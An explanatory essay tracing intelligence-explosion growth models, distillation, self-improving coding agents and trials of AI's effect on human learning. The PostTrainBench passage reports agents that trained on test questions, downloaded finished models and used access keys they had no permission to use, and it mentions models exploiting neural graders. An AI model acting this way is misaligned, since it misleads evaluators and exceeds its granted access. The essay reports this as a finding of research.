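dI/dt = c · I^p

Here *I* is the system's ability and d*I*/d*t* is how fast it is rising. The constant *c* sets the overall pace, and *p* determines how strongly present ability affects that pace. If ability starts at 1, the solution is *I* = [1 + (1 − *p*)*ct*]^(1/(1 − *p*)) when *p* ≠ 1 and *I* = *e*^(*ct*) when *p* = 1. The table uses *c* = 0.1, so every system starts out growing at 10% a year.

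| *p* | First three doublings, in years | Ability after 9 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6 | 2.1 | rises without limit, but doublings take longer and longer |
| 1 | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 | 2.5 | doubles at a steady rate |
| 1.5 | 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 | 3.3 | infinite after 20 years |
| 2 | 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 10 | infinite after 10 years |

Each doubling takes 2^(1 − *p*) times as long as the one before. All the doublings fit into a finite time only when *p* is above 1, as at Moravec's wall. The last row has the same pattern as Yudkowsky's 1996 series. When *p* is below 1, ability still passes every level eventually, so Hall could be right that learning has no ceiling even if an explosion never happens.

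No real system could follow the last two rows to the end. When *p* is 2, ability reaches a billion about a third of a second before the ten years are up, and the next doubling takes half the remaining time. Long before then, the system would run short of something the equation leaves out, such as chips, electricity or experimental results. Chalmers accepted that physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence, but thought human brains were unlikely to be anywhere near the limits.

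In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that a system that feeds its gains back into itself should either peter out or "go FOOM". A gentle takeoff would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. The equation doesn't support such a sharp division. With *p* at 0.5, the system in the table neither stalls nor explodes, and its ability quadruples in 20 years.

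The constant *c* also matters as much as *p* in determining how much warning there will be. If *p* is 0.5 and *c* is 10, ability rises 36-fold in the first year, but if *p* is 1.5 and *c* is 0.001, ability takes 2,000 years to reach infinity. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that its equation means little without an estimate of the growth rate. Yudkowsky had already written that jumps and bottlenecks would make any such calculation hopeless, so he would stick to qualitative predictions. Another reader asked how he could then rule out a takeoff of six months. He answered that you can estimate the size of the keyhole without predicting the path, but he gave no figure for its size.

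### Yudkowsky's reactor and Bostrom's ratio

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to make the question more precise. He now called returns to improvement "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

He developed his chain-reaction analogy with figures from the first artificial nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, so *k* was barely above 1, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late, and without them the reaction would have died away. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is 1,200 times as fast for the same return on each neutron. Similarly, an AI that rewrites its own software gets its returns sooner than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

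Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes and the best argument for each. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 because most problems need exponentially more work for each equal step forward. For example, if improvement equals the base-10 logarithm of work, a million units of work bring an improvement of 6, and putting those 6 units back in raises the total improvement only to about 6.000003. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is just above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth everywhere. This was roughly Hanson's view. In an "intelligence explosion", prompt *k* is well above 1. The argument is that later steps in human evolution did not take ten times as long as earlier ones, even though the evolutionary process itself did not improve.

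Each argument draws on a different part of the past, so Yudkowsky asked people to write down their return curves and say which historical facts would disprove those curves. He hoped this might settle whether self-improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion, but doubted that anyone could work out when.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) modeled the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as effort divided by resistance. Bostrom called the effort applied to improving the system "optimization power" and the system's resistance to improvement "recalcitrance". The effort comes partly from people and partly from the system itself. If people supply 100 units of effort and the system supplies one unit for each point of its ability, people still do two-thirds of the work when the system is at 50 points. Above 100 points, the system does most of the work. Bostrom called this threshold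 the crossover.

The ratio is close to a definition, because any rate of progress is effort divided by difficulty. It is still useful, because Hanson and Yudkowsky had often been arguing about different parts of it. Hanson's point that design tasks get harder is about resistance, while Yudkowsky's point that a smarter AI is a better researcher is about effort. In the growth law, if effort grows as *I*^*a* and resistance grows as *I*^*b*, then *p* is *a* − *b*. After the crossover, if effort rises in proportion to ability, growth is exponential when resistance stays the same, faster when it falls, and slower when it rises.

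By 2014 it was fairly clear what to measure, but nobody had good values for *a*, *b* or *c*, and nearly all the available history was about human researchers, whose brains stayed the same. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), Thorstad argued that Chalmers and Bostrom had failed to justify their assumptions about growth and that these assumptions were scientifically implausible. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) notes that recent work still treats the strength of the self-improvement loop as the unknown quantity.

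## 2015 to 2026: AI models that make other models more capable

Researchers routinely train a weak neural network on the output of a strong one, then test what the weak one can do without help. Nobody could run a similar experiment on a human researcher, upgrading the person and then measuring what they achieved.

### Distillation

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network using the output probabilities of a larger one. They called the method *distillation*, and the large and small networks are usually known as the teacher and the student. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than human labels. A label for an image of a handwritten 2 gives only the right answer, but the teacher gives every digit a probability. If the 2 has a curled tail, for example, the teacher might give 3 a higher probability than 7.

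The wrong answers normally get probabilities too small to teach the student much. A network computes a score *z* for each digit and turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*T*, the temperature, is normally 1. If the scores for 2, 3 and 7 are 10, 4 and 1, and we ignore the other digits, the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%. Raising the temperature to 5 changes them to 68%, 21% and 11%, which makes the resemblance to a 3 easy to see.

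The teacher labels a set of images at the high temperature. The student, running at the same temperature, adjusts its connections until its probabilities come close to the teacher's, and then goes back to a temperature of 1. If the researchers also have the right answers, they add a second term. Training then tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = w · T² · H(p, q_T) + (1 − w) · H(y, q₁)

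Here *p* is the teacher's softened probabilities, q_T is the student's at the same temperature, q₁ is the student's at a temperature of 1, and *y* is the right answer. H(p, q) = −Σ p_i log q_i, which is smallest when *q* matches *p*. The factor T² compensates for the high temperature, which weakens the first term's effect on the student by about the same factor. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with most of the weight, *w*, on the teacher.

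On a standard test of 10,000 digits, their teacher made 67 mistakes. A smaller network made 146 when it learned from the right answers alone, and 74 when it also learned to match the teacher. The small network therefore had room for a much better solution all along, but ordinary training had not found it. (The comparison flatters distillation somewhat, because the network with 146 mistakes had none of the usual protections against memorising its examples.)

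They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they made one correction to how readily it answered "3", the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the teacher's outputs for other digits, which included a small probability that each image was a 3.

### Learning from a teacher or by trial and error

With language models, the student usually learns from text that the teacher writes. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The teacher solves problems and writes out its reasoning, and the researchers keep the solutions that end in the right answer. They then train the student to make those solutions more probable, word by word. The loss is −Σ log P(r, y | x), where *x* is a problem, *r* the teacher's reasoning,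 *y* its answer and *P* the student's probability of writing *r* and *y* when given *x*.

The Chinese company DeepSeek compared this with the main alternative in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started with a model of 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a network has learned. They trained one version by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. It trained for more than 10,000 steps. Another version just learned to imitate 800,000 examples produced with R1, a much larger model. The scores are percentages of problems solved on the first attempt:

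| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

R1 itself scored 79.8 on AIME, so the student got most of the way to its teacher.

A likely reason for the difference is that a model learning by trial and error has to find a good solution before it can learn from it. DeepSeek's method has the model answer each question 16 times and compares each answer with the group's average. If all 16 are wrong, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 0.16% chance of solving it at least once in 16, whereas a teacher can show it a solution immediately. In early experiments, DeepSeek's models with 7 and 16 billion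 parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME by reinforcement learning alone. A different 7-billion-parameter model, already specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary version, so small models can sometimes make progress without a teacher.

Distillation's lead over reinforcement learning depends on how well the developers do the reinforcement learning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) averages DeepSeek's results on four tests, giving 71.55 for distillation and 58.45 for reinforcement learning, but cites a similar comparison by the French company Mistral in which distillation won by only 60.71 to 58.91. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two models started from the same 32-billion-parameter base, and the one trained with a newer recipe beat the one distilled from R1 on three mathematics tests, with an average of 93.6%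 to 91.4%. Those tests are easier than AIME, and both models scored near the maximum.

The newer result contradicts the claim that a small model needs a teacher to do well, but a strong model can still make a weak one more capable. DeepSeek also concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require larger models and more reinforcement learning. That seems right, since distillation requires a strong teacher, and the first one has to be produced some other way.

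### How much a small model can take in

Vinge doubted that a dog's mind could reach human insight at any speed. DeepSeek's student models give some evidence on whether small size similarly limits AI models. Four of them came from the same family and were trained on the same R1 examples. With 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, they scored 28.9%, 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6% on AIME. Added size raised scores much more at the bottom of that range than at the top.

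*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) gives a theory of the limit for a simple case, where the student learns to sort things into two classes. The difference between the student's starting rule and the teacher's can be pictured as an arrow. A student with enough capacity can move along the whole arrow, but a smaller one can move only in certain directions. For example, if the arrow goes 3 units east and 4 north, the student starts 5 units from the teacher. If it can move only east and west, examples that teach "north" don't help it, and it can never get closer than 4 units, however many examples it trains on.

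A stronger teacher model can produce a worse student model. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to reasoning too complex for a small model to learn, and describes a remedy, which is to start with an easier teacher and switch to harder ones as the student improves.

Kajitsuka and colleagues doubted that this matters much in practice. Earlier experiments had compared students only after distillation, never with the same students beforehand. When Kajitsuka and colleagues made that comparison on mathematics, they found that distillation had lowered the score in most cases, so the comparison between teachers had mostly shown which one did less harm. The students had already been trained extensively, and imitating a teacher may have damaged abilities they already had.

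They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers did far better than the students. When the teachers had 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, and on eight of those the smallest students tended to do better with the smaller teacher. When the teachers differed in how long they reasoned, that pattern appeared on only two of ten tasks. If one teacher was much better at a task than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's. Most of the better teacher's advantage came from supplying more correct examples, because it solved more problems, rather than from better explanations. Nearly all of these results come from single runs on small tests, so the exact counts could easily change.

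### A model with time to think can teach itself

A model can also act as its own teacher by using more computation. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned Go this way in 2017, starting from the rules and playing against itself. For each position, its network gave each move a probability and estimated who would win. A search then used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations, and usually chose better moves than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner, then ran the search again with the improved network.

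This resembles Ashby's generate-and-select scheme, except that the generator learns from the selected results. It is also a form of distillation, in which the generator learns to imitate the search.

DeepMind's 2017 paper reported that the finished network had an Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Taken literally, the gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But 3,055 was close to the 3,144 of an earlier AlphaGo, which used search when it beat the European champion in 2015. Training had therefore built much of the benefit of search into the network's first guess, though the full program still depended heavily on search. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that people designed the learning algorithm and that it stayed fixed, so in Yudkowsky's terms this was weak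 self-improvement.

A simple way to use more thinking with a language model is to run many copies on the same problem and take the most common answer. This raises R1's score on AIME from 79.8% to 86.7%. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length, improves only from 9.3% to 13.4% with 64 attempts. This kind of voting helps when the right answer is already the most common one or close to it, so a model has to be fairly good before running more copies helps much.

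Most questions, unlike games of Go, have no fixed rules for judging the result. Paul Christiano proposed a way to train models on such questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a basic version. A person answers a question with a model's help, and the model then learns to imitate that answer. The person can now tackle a harder question with the improved model, and the cycle repeats. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei called this *iterated amplification* in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). The training signal comes from combining the answers to easier subquestions, with no external reward.

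Suppose a model can check one page of a contract, and a person can combine reports on two halves into a report on the whole. After one cycle the model can check two pages, and after ten it can check 1,024. This works only if the question divides into parts that someone can answer separately. If a clause on page 3 changes the meaning of one on page 900, the change could be missed unless the reports mention both clauses. Errors can also build up. Checking 1,024 pages takes 1,023 combinations, and if each has a 1% chance of spoiling the result, the final report is sound about three times in 100,000.

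Christiano and colleagues showed that the method could learn complex behaviour, but they showed this only on algorithmic problems. In 2021 OpenAI applied the idea of dividing a task to book summaries. A model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised the summaries. The complete scheme does not seem to have become a standard way to train large models, but a simpler loop has. The model answers each question many times, the developers keep the good answers, and the model trains on those. This loop was one stage in the training of R1.

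### When a model marks its own work

That simpler loop needs some way to tell good answers from bad. R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, had no stronger teacher and no human examples of reasoning, but its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. It found its own solutions, and a separate program checked them by comparing mathematical answers with an answer key and running code against prepared tests. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to grade answers at this stage, because a model in long training learns to exploit their mistakes.

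Without an answer key, the model has to check its own work, and this can help only if checking is easier for it than solving. Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers right and, when checking, accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. About 63% of the accepted answers are right, so training on them should improve the model. If it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, 30% of the accepted answers are still right, and it has learned nothing. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) uses this difference between solving and checking to model how such training progresses.

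If the 63% model used the same checker again, 87% of the accepted answers would be right. But this assumes the checker's mistakes are random. A model that has learned a false rule of algebra will probably use it both to solve a problem and to check the solution, so each round of training could reinforce the error.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments in which models trained on their own answers to puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. A puzzle with eight people has 256 possible solutions, but checking one only means going through what eight people said, so checking should be much easier than solving the puzzle. Yet even a model with 27 billion parameters had trouble checking solutions. Self-training mainly made the models more confident in approaches they already used, and the largest gains came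 from a final round that used correct marks from an outside source. The gap was wider on open-ended problems, where a flawed argument can look convincing.

Developers can also train models to check their own answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training that alternated between solving and checking raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six tests from 20.2% to 22.7%. Its score on AIME problems rose from 0.8% to 4.2%. The gains are small, but they suggest that practice at checking can also improve solving.

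### Agents that rewrite their own code

An *agent* is a model plus a program, often called a scaffold, that gives the model tools, selects its input and lets it try again. Since about 2024, several teams have built agents that edit this program. *Darwin Gödel Machine* replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. It starts with a simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the resulting agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

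The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The system kept weaker agents as well as the current best one. This mattered because performance fell twice, then recovered, along the line of agents that led to the final best agent. One run took about two weeks.

Later systems changed how the agent learns from its failures. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent could compare several of its own attempts, or compare its attempt with one by an agent from another branch of the family tree. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a system called AIDE² rewrote an agent that does AI research. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) also lists results for an earlier system, SICA. Most of the scores below come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real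 faults in Python software, or Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

| System | Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | SWE-bench Verified, random subset | 17% | 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot, full | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot, full | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
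| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |
| AIDE² | average score on its own research tasks | 0.703 | 0.778 |

In every row, only the program around the model changed. The gains can carry over to other models. When the Darwin Gödel Machine team put a newer model into their first and best agents, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

Some of the large gains are partly due to low starting points, since several teams deliberately began with a bare agent. The rise from 68.3% to 78.3% is also only six more tasks out of 60. The most demanding comparison is between AIDE²'s best agent and one that people had spent two years developing. The human-developed agent scored 0.749 on the same research tasks, and AIDE²'s best agent also matched or beat it on four benchmarks that weren't used in the run. A better scaffold doesn't help with every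 task, though. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA's scaffold gave no gain over the bare model on contest mathematics and graduate-level science, where better editing tools are little use.

### Whether the improver improved

An agent that gets better at fixing software does not necessarily get better at improving agents. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the defining question is whether a change that the system keeps affects how it produces the next one. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which agents to develop by how well their whole branch has performed, because the best current agent may not have the best descendants.

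AIDE² mostly fails the survey's test, despite its paper's title. During the eight-day run, a human-built agent did all the rewriting and was never changed itself, so this was A improving B. It proposed 99 rewrites, and seven set a new best score, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Srikanth and colleagues also gave the rewriting job to one of the discovered agents. It produced improvements too, but the results were too noisy, and too expensive to repeat, for them to tell whether it did the job better than the human-built agent.

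Zhang and colleagues came closer to an answer in *Hyperagents*. Their system has one part that does tasks and another that rewrites both the first part and itself. They first let the system develop by reviewing papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot. Then they froze the rewriting part and gave it a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. This is close to the test that Goertzel's team could have run on Novamente in 2002.

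After 50 rounds on the same starting material, the original improver typically raised the grading score by 0.0 and the improved one by 0.62. The improved one had built itself a memory and a record of which changes worked. People had customised a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine for the first two subjects, and an improver from that version also scored 0.0 on the new subject.

So the improver did get better, and what it had learned was useful on a new subject. But the starting agent scored zero partly because its answers were in the wrong format, which is easy to fix once noticed. And when both systems could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the one with the head start reached 0.64 and the one without it reached 0.61, a difference that could be chance. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

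### Agents that retrain models

Changing the scaffold doesn't change the model's own knowledge or reasoning. To change those, an agent has to retrain a model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents could do this. Each agent was given a small model that had been trained on a lot of text but had little further training, along with one powerful chip and ten hours. The agent had to find its own data, write its own training program and raise the model's score on a chosen test.

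In March 2026 the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the small models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own finished versions of those models averaged 51.1%. Much of the agent's gain may have come from teaching the models how to answer test questions, since the untrained models scored 18.1% when shown a few worked examples first. But agents were improving quickly. A Claude model from September 2025 had reached 9.9%, and one from November had reached 17.1%.

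Agents sometimes beat professionals at training models for narrow targets. One agent trained a Google model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent trained its model for only that test, while Google had trained its version to be good at many things.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found but had no permission to use. Ashby's amplifier had the same weakness, since it accepted anything that passed its test. Rank and colleagues had another AI model look for some of these tricks, and they gave any run it caught the untrained model's score.

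## 2023 to 2026: what AI does to the abilities of people who use it

Researchers can't copy a person the way they can copy a model, so they compare groups of people with and without AI. Some experiments measure how well people perform with AI's help, and others measure their ability without it. The two kinds have produced quite different results.

### With the AI in hand

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who got an AI assistant at different times. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and weaker agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

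A staggered introduction is weaker evidence than random assignment, because the early and late groups may differ in other ways. But *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a large randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which service agents could use, change or ignore. Service became faster and customer ratings rose, most of all for the fifth of agents with the lowest initial ratings. A plausible reason is that customers often ask the same questions, so an assistant can give beginners answers that veterans already know.

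In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a business adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and followed all 640 for five months. They found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. But the adviser made owners whose businesses had been doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The difference seemed to come from which advice the owners followed, rather than from the questions they asked or the advice they got.

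This fits Ashby's view that producing options is easy and intelligence lies in selecting the right one. A support agent mostly decides whether to send a suggested reply, and the customer soon complains if it is wrong. A shopkeeper with ten suggestions has to judge which one suits her shop, and she may not learn for months whether she chose well.

AI slowed down some experienced programmers in early 2025, even though they should have been good at judging suggestions about their own code. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 programmers to list real tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut their time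 by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

These programmers already knew their projects very well, and fewer than half had used the main AI editor before, so we can learn little from the slowdown about beginners or later tools. The finding that people misjudge how much AI helps them may remain true for longer.

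METR (2026), the research group behind the trial, ran another starting in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. The ten programmers who returned took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less. The uncertainty range for both estimates includes no change.

METR thinks AI probably saves more time than the experiment measured, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Suppose a programmer has one such task and nine others that each take two hours without AI and 5% less with it. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to about 19, but if the programmer withheld the longest task, the experiment would measure a saving of only 5%.

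The tasks that people did submit show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

### After the AI is gone

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, divided roughly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey into three groups for mathematics practice. One group had ordinary GPT-4, one had a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and one had no AI. Ordinary GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48%, and the hint version raised them by 127%. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI. The hint version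 largely avoided this loss, but it did not clearly improve exam scores.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that adults who had used a chatbot for about 15 minutes did worse once it was taken away. Participants worked through 12 fraction problems, with or without a chatbot that already had the answers, and then everyone did three more without it. The chatbot group solved 57% of the last three, and the others solved 74%. But Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12. Weak participants could easily pass that threshold with a chatbot, so the chatbot group may have kept more of them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a test that everyone took beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

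In the repeat, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without a chatbot, and those who had ignored it solved 89%. They had all started at about the same level, but they chose how to use the chatbot, so asking for answers may partly be a sign of low motivation. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions, so the people who had asked for answers more likely lost practice and patience, since they also skipped more problems at the end.

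Other trials found gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. That is 0.28 standard deviations (SD), enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 SD, though that result could more easily be due to chance. Some students with AI access admitted breaking the rules on the first test, and excluding them reduces the first gain to 0.15 SD. None broke the rules on the second test.

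Here too, the effect seemed to depend on whether the student or the AI did the work. Students who had the AI write for them submitted essays 1.5 SD better than those of the group without AI, but they had lost this advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. Students who mostly asked for explanations kept a lead on the test. The comparison is shaky because only 9% of the AI users, perhaps seven people, delegated everything. Stronger support comes from six experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, in which researchers randomly steered some learners towards using the same AI as a tutor. This raised later test scores in four of the six.

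The students misjudged AI's effect, as the programmers had. Those without it thought it would have raised their second test score by about 25 points, more than six times the real effect.

The gains may also depend on what people are learning. A good explanation can give someone most of what she needs to answer factual questions about gene editing, but she learns to manipulate fractions mainly by practicing. If so, the same chatbot could help her learn about gene editing but harm her learning of fractions.

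Outside experiments, students often use AI without guidance. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems that a chatbot could easily do for the student with problems where this was harder, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that AI reduced both study time and how much students learned. The study did not assign students at random, so something else that changed over the same years could explain part of the result.

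Teachers can guide how students use AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, with 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors designed their own AI tools, including coaches that answered questions with questions, simulated clients for students to interview, and unlimited exam practice. Li and colleagues randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term, then compared how their exam results had changed from earlier years. Students could not use AI in the exams. Scores rose by 0.32 SD when each student counted equally and by 0.26 SD when each class did, though the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice as large.

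That is a large gain for education, where the typical randomised trial in schools finds an effect of about 0.1 SD. But the gain combines the effect of the AI with the effect of a teacher rethinking a course. To separate them, the researchers would have needed a third set of classes whose instructors put in the same effort without AI. Students reported no greater satisfaction with the courses, so a general rise in enthusiasm doesn't seem to explain the result.

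A British school trial of an AI tutor also found short-term gains, in written science answers. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) calls that evidence preliminary, because many pupils dropped out and the follow-up was short. The company that sells the tutor paid for the evaluation.

### An hour with a tutor, and whether it feeds on itself

The people on the Extropians list hoped that a smarter mind would teach them. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), who work for the company Handshake AI, compared AI teaching with human teaching. They tested 2,383 students on questions like those in the GRE, an American exam for graduate school admission. Each student took a test, spent an hour with a human tutor, an AI tutor or unrelated videos, and then took another test alone.

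AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, or roughly one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did 0.6 points better than AI tutors, a difference small enough for Northcutt and colleagues to count the two as equivalent overall. They could not establish equivalence for the verbal questions alone. One of the AI tutors cost under seven cents a session.

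So AI tutors could teach about as well as professionals in this setting, and far more people could afford them. But the students took the second test straight after the lesson, and some of their gains may have been exam technique they would soon forget. Matching a human tutor is also much less than people on the lists expected from a superintelligence.

Northcutt and colleagues cite Good, Vinge and Engelbart, and propose that people could use teaching technology to improve themselves recursively. They set three conditions for this: the technology must make people more capable, more capable people must be better at using it, and better use must lead to further gains. Their experiment tests only the first condition.

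Researchers could test the second condition much as Zhang and colleagues tested their self-rewriting agents. They could tutor one of two groups of students in mathematics, then give both groups the same AI tutor for an unrelated subject. If the group tutored in mathematics learned the new subject faster, the earlier lessons would have made those students better learners in general. Even then, the feedback loop would be weak, because most students never build teaching technology and would depend mainly on other people and machines to improve the tutors.

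### Finney's test today

In 2002 Finney asked whether a junior high class with every available tool could answer even one question from the Putnam. The most recent contest with published results was in December 2025. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's program, AxiomProver, solved all 12 problems, eight of them within the exam time. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Another system, running on general-purpose models from the large AI companies, also solved all 12.

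For comparison, 4,335 undergraduates took the exam. The best student scored 110 out of 120 and the median score was 2, according to *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) from the MAA, which runs the exam.

A thirteen-year-old with such a system could therefore hand in better answers than the best student. Finney was wrong about what a class could do with its tools. Yudkowsky, who found Vinge's story reasonable, was right, including about the decade. But AxiomProver needs only the question from the pupil, so she contributes no more than if she had asked a mathematician for the answer.

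You can test whether a student understands a proof by taking the machine away and changing the question. If she hands in a machine's answer to the 2000 question about runs of three consecutive integers that are each a sum of two squares, you could ask her whether there is a run of four. There isn't, because a square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when you divide it by 4, so a sum of two squares never leaves 3, and one of any four consecutive integers always does. The formula for runs of three doesn't show this, but she has a chance of working it out if she understands why some numbers are sums of two squares and others aren't.

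Some machine proofs are hard to learn from. Axiom's own mathematicians had trouble following the proof of a problem about coloured points until they drew a diagram by hand. For another problem, one of them had a solution that fits in a single picture, while the program wrote 1,061 lines of case-by-case checking. But other machine ideas can be grasped in a minute and used again. One problem was to find the smallest possible size for 2,025 matrices, arranged in a circle, that commute only with their neighbours. The program turned the matrices into directions in space, each perpendicular to the next.

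Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, tested whether students who submit better proofs with AI help can also write better proofs without it. They gave 153 students in a university course on proofs access to AI help, half of them earlier than the rest. While only the early group had access, they scored 2.6 points higher on homework but no better on the next exam, which they took without AI. Once everyone had access, students who sent the chatbot 100 more messages scored about 3 points lower on the following exam. Struggling students may have asked for more help, but Chen and colleagues found no such link for a second tool, which commented on a proof only after the student had tried to write one.

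*What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (Bradford, 2026), an account by a high-school student in New York, describes the same split in school contests. Canada used to offer a take-home test as one route towards its olympiad team. Then, for the first time, students needed a perfect score to advance, and the organisers ended the test because they suspected cheating. In supervised contests, Bradford sees little change in how well students do. This is only one competitor's impression, but it fits the trials. Bradford once spent forty minutes solving an original problem, then gave it to GPT-6, which found a much cleaner solution in about three minutes.

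### Embryos, implants and a halt to AI

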